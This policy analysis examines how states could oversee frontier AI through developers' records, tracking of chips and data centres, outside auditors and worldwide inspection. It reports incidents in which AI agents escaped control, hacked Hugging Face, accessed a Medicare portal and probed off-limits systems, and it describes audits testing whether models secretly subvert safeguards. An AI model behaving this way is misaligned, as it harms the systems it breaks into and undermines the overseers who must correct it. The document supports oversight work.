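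Open models can also help with defence. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to defend itself during the July attack. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replies in the same article that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The disagreement is partly about timing, so it matters how soon open models match the best hosted ones.

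Epoch AI compares open-weight and closed models using an index that combines many benchmarks. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the gap had widened slightly from around three months in October 2025.

For hacking, AISI found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In one of its tests, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later result, from October 2026, in which GLM-5.3 trailed by six to seven months. The two organisations used different tests, so comparing their figures doesn't establish whether the gap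 is widening or narrowing.

The real lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. It concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones suggest. If that applied to Epoch's estimate of four months, the real lag would be seven or eight months. AISI also cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

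Even an eight-month lead over models with published weights would be short for oversight. A developer may control every instance of its newest model, decide who can use its most dangerous abilities and keep perfect logs, but within a year somebody else will probably have published weights with similar abilities, and no control office will cover them. Central control therefore gives people time to prepare, which for hacking means fixing software weaknesses before many more people can exploit them.

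This has to happen quickly. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had published the fixes in its code but had not yet sent them to users.

### Chips and power as the physical handle

Whoever holds a copy still needs machines to run it. The example model takes up 1.05 TB, so six chips with 192 GB of memory each can hold the weights, and eight leave room for the agents' contexts. At 500 tokens per action, the 30,000 agents produce 500,000 tokens a second. If an eight-chip server can produce 5,000 tokens a second, the agents need the 100 servers assumed earlier, or 800 chips. At 1.5 kW per chip, including cooling, the servers draw 1.2 MW, about as much as a thousand American homes.

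Somebody who steals an AI model's file still needs chips to run it. A single server with eight chips could run about 300 agents. Renting it at $4 per chip per hour would cost $32 an hour, or about 11 cents per agent. The need for chips is therefore a much greater obstacle to running a large number of agents than to running a small operation.

Sastry and colleagues (2024) argued that governments can regulate AI through compute because of four properties. The table tests each against later evidence.

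| Property | Evidence for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable: outsiders can find it | A site with 100,000 chips draws about 150 MW | One server with eight chips is easy to hide |
| Excludable: suppliers can withhold it | DeepSeek could get only a fraction of the chips it wanted | A buyer without chips can rent them abroad |
| Quantifiable: an inspector can count it | Chips are separate objects | The work that each chip can do keeps growing |
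| Concentrated in supply | Very few companies can make advanced chips | Rival suppliers are growing, and millions of people own graphics cards |

There is strong evidence that AI chip production and computing capacity are concentrated in a few companies and countries. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* estimates that Nvidia has 80–95% of the market for AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can supply. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China has 15%.

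Withholding chips also has a measurable effect. According to leaked remarks reported by Transformer, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's chips to train a leading model but could get only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. Liang may have had reasons to stress the shortage, but his account is plausible because all Chinese AI companies must share Huawei's expected output of 750,000 chips for the year. However, a White House official said that Moonshot got around the restrictions on Nvidia's chips for Kimi K3 through smuggling or by using machines in Thailand remotely.

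The main objection is that models need less and less compute. DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4's performance in late 2024 for roughly a tenth of the training cost. IAPS answers that developers use such savings to train larger models and serve more customers, so their demand for chips keeps rising. This is supported by Epoch AI's finding that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

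The answer holds for the most capable models. It doesn't help an overseer who worries about one ability, such as breaking into company networks, because the compute needed for a fixed ability still falls. If it fell by two thirds a year, the 800 chips in the example would become about 270 after one year, 90 after two and 30 after three. An inspector who looked only for sites with at least 800 chips would soon miss the same 30,000 agents.

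Smaller models make control through hardware even harder. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less. No inspector can keep track of everyone who owns such a card. But each card can run only a few agents at once. If it ran five, someone who wanted 30,000 agents would need 6,000 cards and the electricity to run them, which a supplier or power company might notice.

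Control over chips therefore works best against large deployments and the training of new leading models, and poorly against a few instances of an older model. Within those limits, material accounting becomes possible again. An inspector can add a data centre's deliveries of chips to its opening stock, subtract disposals and compare the result with a count. A site with 800 chips should be able to run about 30,000 agents like those in the example. If its owner reports 10,000, the inspector can ask what the other chips are used for, even without knowing which weights they hold.

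## How much capacity does a state need?

A state could take on any of three jobs. Supervising only the few developers that train the leading models, using records they already keep, would cost the least. Counting chips at a data centre would cost more, and looking for every copy of a capable model, whoever runs it, would cost far more still.

| Job | What the state must see | Whom it must employ | What it can enforce |
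|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising a few developers | Logs, incident files, lists of checkpoints, test results | Engineers, model testers, lawyers, case officers | Fines, corrections, withdrawal of a hosted model |
| Tracking chips and data centres | Sales, deliveries, power use, the machines themselves | Export officers, customs staff, site inspectors | Export bans, seizures, closure of a site |
| Finding copies run by anyone | Small clusters, rented chips, private machines | Intelligence analysts, police, inspectors in many countries | Searches and seizures where it has jurisdiction |

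### Supervising a developer through its own records

A supervisor has to find out whether a developer's monitors work and whether people act on what they report. The monitors already read all the logs, so the supervisor needs only a sample of them, along with the incident files, the list of checkpoints and the times of stop orders.

About 50 flagged transcripts reach a person at Anthropic each week. If a supervisor reread those and a random 500 of the ones that automated review dismissed, at 15 minutes each, the work would take about 138 hours a week, or five people with 30 productive hours each. If 1% of the dismissed transcripts deserved a person's attention, the sample would contain about five a week. If only one in 10,000 did, the supervisor would find one about every 20 weeks, and would learn more by planting test cases.

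If two security engineers, two model testers, a lawyer and a case officer joined these five, each developer would have 11 supervisors, and ten developers would need 110. At €120,000 a year each, including overheads, they would cost about €13 million a year.

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists a similar mixture of technical, legal and administrative jobs. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It wants to hire about 40 people during 2027, if the budget allows. It is looking for technologists, including specialists in securing model weights, testing models and chips. It also wants lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, who would sort incoming messages, track each company's case and flag missed deadlines.

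The clerical posts matter more than they might seem to. OpenAI's staff failed to connect the warnings before the Hugging Face breach, and a supervisor of ten companies could easily make the same mistake if nobody kept its files in order.

The contracts start at one year and can run for six at most. An engineer may therefore have to leave after learning how a developer's systems fit together, and quite possibly go to work for a developer.

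### What existing offices have to work with

The EU AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units that do most of the enforcement employ 71 people in total. The office's 2025 budget was €46.5 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

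The table compares it with four other bodies. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces export controls, including those on AI chips. The IAEA's safeguards department inspects nuclear sites. The figures for these four are rounded, and some are one to three years old.

| Body | Staff | Budget | Whom or what it supervises |
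|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 140, including 71 in enforcement units | €46.5 million | Providers of general-purpose models: more than 30, exact number missing |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff, total missing | About £66 million a year | Nobody: developers cooperate voluntarily |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Missing | About $10 million a year | Nobody: developers cooperate voluntarily |
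| US Bureau of Industry and Security | Just under 600, including about a dozen export officers abroad | About $235 million a year | All exporters of controlled goods, number missing |
| IAEA Department of Safeguards | About 900 | About €150 million a year | About 1,300 nuclear facilities and other sites |

On these figures, the AI Office has up to two enforcement staff per company and the IAEA has 0.7 people per site. These ratios can't be compared directly to judge how closely each body supervises AI or plutonium, because a nuclear site holds a measured stock that changes slowly, while a single AI developer may run tens of thousands of agents and replace its models several times a year. The AI Office's enforcement units also deal with banned practices and rules for other AI systems. BIS spends much of its time on goods unrelated to AI, and the British institute's budget pays for research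 as well as tests.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If all 40 planned recruits joined the 71 people in the enforcement units, the total would be 111, or 49 short. That total is close to the 110 estimated above, but the estimate was for staff who work only on ten developers.

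A panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and the national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. This is useful to a small office because one employee who knows where the relevant file is can save an investigator weeks of searching.

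### Europe's powers and their first use

The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, order corrections, and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission can also interview staff during an investigation. In extreme cases it can restrict or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

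The European Commission first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information. One covered safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine.

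Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October about the summer's incidents. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had taken place in Europe.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained the new questions in an interview covered by ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had reported incidents, as the AI Act requires, but the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. This seriously limits supervision through records, because even with a legal demand, regulators can't obtain logs that nobody kept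 or reports of incidents that nobody noticed.

By early December the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Four months is not slow for a regulator that must be able to defend its decision in court, but the attack on Hugging Face was over in about two and a half days.

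The Commission may also face a dispute over its jurisdiction. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act covers these cases. The Act exempts research activities, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on internal research models. But Bloomberg's sources say the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption applies, Europe's supervisors will have strong powers over the models that developers sell but weak powers over the newer models inside their laboratories, where the worst incidents of the summer began.

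According to etailment, the Commission is building secure test environments so that it can examine the most advanced models itself. This will make it less dependent on the companies for learning what a model can do, but it will still need the developers' logs to find out what 30,000 agents did on a given day.

### When the state learns only from the developer

AI agents gained access to a Medicare portal on 18 June 2026, and the developer didn't tell the government until 10 September, 84 days later. At the rate assumed for the running example, a single agent could take about 242,000 actions in that time.

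More officials would not have shortened the delay. The government could not begin its own work, such as finding out which records the agents had opened and whom to warn, until somebody told it where to look. The developer first had to notice the access, understand what it meant and decide to report it, and a failure at any of these steps would have left the government unaware. The delay was not unusual. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that AI companies have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

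Reporting deadlines are the usual remedy. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

Such a deadline begins when the developer discovers the incident, so it doesn't speed up detection. The definition of an incident also matters. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a model deceiving the developer to get around its controls can count separately. Agents that entered a health database and hurt nobody might fall outside both categories.

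The penalties are also small. SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and the RAISE Act allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with annual sales of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. A fine of that size would deter few companies, although a finding that a company broke the law might still worry its customers and insurers.

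The state can avoid some of this dependence by keeping good logs of its own systems. If the Medicare portal recorded which credential opened which record, and its operators looked for unusual patterns, they might detect an intruder before the developer did. This is ordinary computer security, and it works against any intruder, including agents that no known developer controls.

### California's suit against OpenAI

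California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. At the end of that month he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, which his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's Office, in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Its lawsuit relies on laws much older than AI agents. It alleges that OpenAI broke consumer protection law by misleading people about its safety practices, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning an activity that endangers the community. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes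 After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Attorney General Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the practices he objects to.

California says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during tests. According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, the complaint describes unauthorised access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information.

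Bonta's investigators don't claim to know what happened in all 80 cases. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's inquiries. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes the complaint as saying the company answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", its own blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

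This is one side's account, and no court has tested it. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and was engaging constructively with Bonta's office. He also objected that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

Even on OpenAI's account, a subpoena is a poor tool for routine oversight. Investigators have to describe the documents they want before they have seen any, and the company's lawyers can argue over each request. The suit came about seven weeks after the subpoena. A supervisor with standing access to the incident files could have opened all 80 in an afternoon. Four investigators spending two working days on each file could then have finished in eight weeks.

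The suit may still achieve what a small fine can't, because a judge can order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and punish the company for contempt if it disobeys. The court would still need to find somebody with enough staff to check that OpenAI was complying.

### Outside assessors as a substitute for officials

A state that can't hire enough specialists may be able to rely on independent organisations that already employ them. In September 2026, OpenAI and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to strengthen their internal controls and admit outside auditors. On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company presents these agreements as part of its Accord commitments.

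Earlier in the autumn, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Zvi Mowshowitz sets out the terms of the agreements and compares them with this promise.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Time and staff | What the public will learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports, with possible redactions |
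| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Missing | Missing |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Missing | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

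In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers or actions and is rewarded for good ones. This kind of training taught OpenAI's models to probe off-limits systems before the July attack, so it is sensible that METR will examine it.

Apollo's assignment is the most fully described. It will test four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting controls, that models don't do so in demanding tests, that they haven't tried to during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Its researchers get access to models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, and can talk to OpenAI's staff.

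Six people working for four months do two person-years of work. The team of 11 in the earlier estimate would do 11 person-years on one developer every year. Apollo's researchers are probably better qualified than most recruits to a government office, and they can concentrate on one question. But the agents will still be running after the researchers' four months end in the spring.

The contract gives Apollo some independence. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo has less freedom to publish what employees say in conversation. It may do so only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can still disclose the refusal.

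METR worked under a similar restriction in an earlier exercise with several developers. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies provided their most capable internal models and much confidential information, then approved what METR could make public. A private report can be franker than a public one, so a government would gain a good deal from a right to receive the private version.

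Critics say that OpenAI's agreements provide much less than employee-level access. Mowshowitz points out that the assessors can't read Slack, where staff discuss their work, that OpenAI limits whom they may talk to, and that none of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety rules. METR had asked to study internal incidents, using the Hugging Face attack as its example, but got a narrower assignment.

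Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed call the arrangement a retreat from Altman's promise and argue that it makes unwelcome facts easy to hide. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after the company had promised them much more. The three have a quarrel with their former employer, but they also worked closely on METR's investigation of the July attack and know what outsiders could see.

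OpenAI says that its rules balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that this is only a first phase. The security concern is reasonable, because each additional person with access to the weights is someone a thief could bribe or impersonate. That justifies strict rules for checkpoints, but it is a weaker reason to keep assessors away from staff discussions. In the July incident, the crucial mistakes were in how staff handled the warnings, and an assessor who examined only the models would have missed them.

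Assessors therefore can't fully replace a state supervisor. They have no power to demand a missing file, impose a fine or stay after the contract expires, and one that hopes for another contract may hesitate to offend the company. Legislation can remove some of these weaknesses. Illinois has an audit law, and members of Congress are debating a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models.

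The state needs far fewer staff of its own if developers are required to undergo audits. If ten developers each produced four audit reports a year, and an official spent two weeks checking each one, two officials could check them all. The state would also need a few specialists to approve auditors and repeat some of their tests, since otherwise nobody would discover that an auditor had become careless.

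### Tracking chips and data centres

Supervising ten developers doesn't cover an unknown company or one running a stolen model. Either would still need chips, so the state can look for the chips instead.

A state that wants to track AI chips has to begin with sales. Nvidia has most of the market, so its records show where most AI chips first went. After that the chips are harder to trace, because the buyer may resell them, move them to another country or rent them out over the internet.

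BIS requires licences for exports of advanced chips to certain countries, and its officers can visit a buyer to check whether the goods are where they should be. It has about a dozen export officers abroad, so it can visit few buyers. In 2025, one officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. The wide range suggests that BIS could see little of the smuggling. The 30,000 agents in the running example need 800 modern chips. Even if they needed three times as many older chips, 140,000 would be enough to run 58 deployments of that size.

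The staff needed for proper inspections would be affordable. If the world had 500 large AI data centres and four inspectors visited each one twice a year for five days each time, the visits would take 20,000 inspector-days a year. If each inspector spent 100 days a year in the field, 200 inspectors would be enough.

Inspectors wouldn't have to check every machine. A site with 100,000 chips has 12,500 servers. If 1% of the servers on the owner's list are missing, inspectors who pick 300 from the list at random and look for their serial numbers have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Finding machines that the owner left off the list takes other methods, such as comparing the site's electricity use with what the declared equipment should use. An extra 1,000 chips would draw about 1.5 MW.

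Getting permission to inspect is a harder problem, because an American officer can visit a data centre in another country only if its government allows it. If it refuses, BIS can do little except block further sales. Export controls also don't work well against the renting of chips. If Moonshot did use machines in Thailand remotely, the chips could have been at the location listed in the paperwork. To detect that kind of use, the state would have to require cloud companies to check who their customers are, and then check that the companies do so.

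### Looking for copies anywhere

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, has described in detail how worldwide inspection might work. Its draft international agreement of November 2025 is meant to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the estimated number used to train GPT-4. The coalition would also restrict research that makes training more efficient.

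Owners would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and keep it where inspectors could monitor it. The coalition would count chips and track new ones from the factory. It would also use intelligence services to look for hidden sites and demand inspections of suspicious sites, and whistleblowers would get protection.

The limit of 16 H100s is very low. Nvidia's B200 does the work of roughly 2.3 H100s, so one server with eight B200s counts as 18 and would need to be registered. A copy of the model could still escape registration, because fifteen H100s have 1.2 TB of memory, enough to hold the 1.05 TB model from the running example. Rounding the weights to half a byte each would also leave room for the agents' contexts, and the cluster might then run 250 agents without breaking the rule.

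MIRI could fairly reply that the draft is meant to prevent the training of more dangerous models, which takes thousands of chips, and that a few hidden copies of today's models are tolerable for that purpose. A state that worries about hacking by existing models can't accept hidden copies as readily.

The most obvious objection is cost, much of which would come from inspecting small sites. If 200,000 of the world's AI chips are in small registered clusters of 32, there are 6,250 sites to inspect. If two inspectors spend two days on each site every year, including travel, the work takes roughly 25,000 inspector-days, or 250 inspectors working 100 days each.

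Finding unregistered clusters would take far more inspectors. Suppose that electricity records, sales data and tips point to 100,000 suspicious premises a year, and that 100 of these contain a hidden cluster. Sending two inspectors to each for one day would take 200,000 inspector-days, or 2,000 inspectors, more than twice the staff of the IAEA's whole safeguards department. They would search 999 premises without a cluster for every one they found, so false alarms would account for nearly all the labour, as they do for the monitors that watch agents.

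The 2,450 inspectors needed for all this would cost $490 million a year at $200,000 each, which several large governments could easily share. The greater sacrifice would be the research and products that people gave up because of the limits on training. Whether that sacrifice is worthwhile depends on how likely one thinks it is that more capable AI would cause a catastrophe.

The privacy objection is hard to answer for small sites. In a large data centre, inspectors can read serial numbers and measure power without seeing customers' data. But most of the 100,000 suspicious premises would be offices, workshops and homes, and many countries require a judge's warrant to search a home. Inspectors would miss many of the hidden clusters if judges demanded good evidence, but if they didn't, officials would search the homes of tens of thousands of people a year for no good reason.

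A government could also abuse such an inspectorate, using it to raid the offices of an opposition newspaper or to learn a foreign rival's secrets. According to press reports in 1999, American intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq for its own spying. Using teams from several countries and limiting inspections to hardware would reduce the danger. But the draft also relies on intelligence services to find hidden sites, and they don't usually tell outsiders how they got their information.

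Finally, countries that refuse to sign could host the machines that the signatories have banned. The signatories could deny them chips, but this would work better to prevent new data centres than to stop the use of chips already delivered.

A state could instead try to make unregistered copies less useful. Blycha and colleagues propose an independent legal registry that ties each agent to a person or company, with registration required to take part in the economy. Banks, shops and government offices would admit only registered agents, and revoking an agent's registration would end its authority everywhere at once. The state would run a registry and leave most of the checking to the organizations that admit agents, which would take far fewer people than searching for hidden machines.

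This would work against agents that try to open an account, sign a contract or receive a payment. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge participants outside the framework as one of its limits. An agent can break into a database without presenting a registration, so the registry would not have protected Hugging Face.
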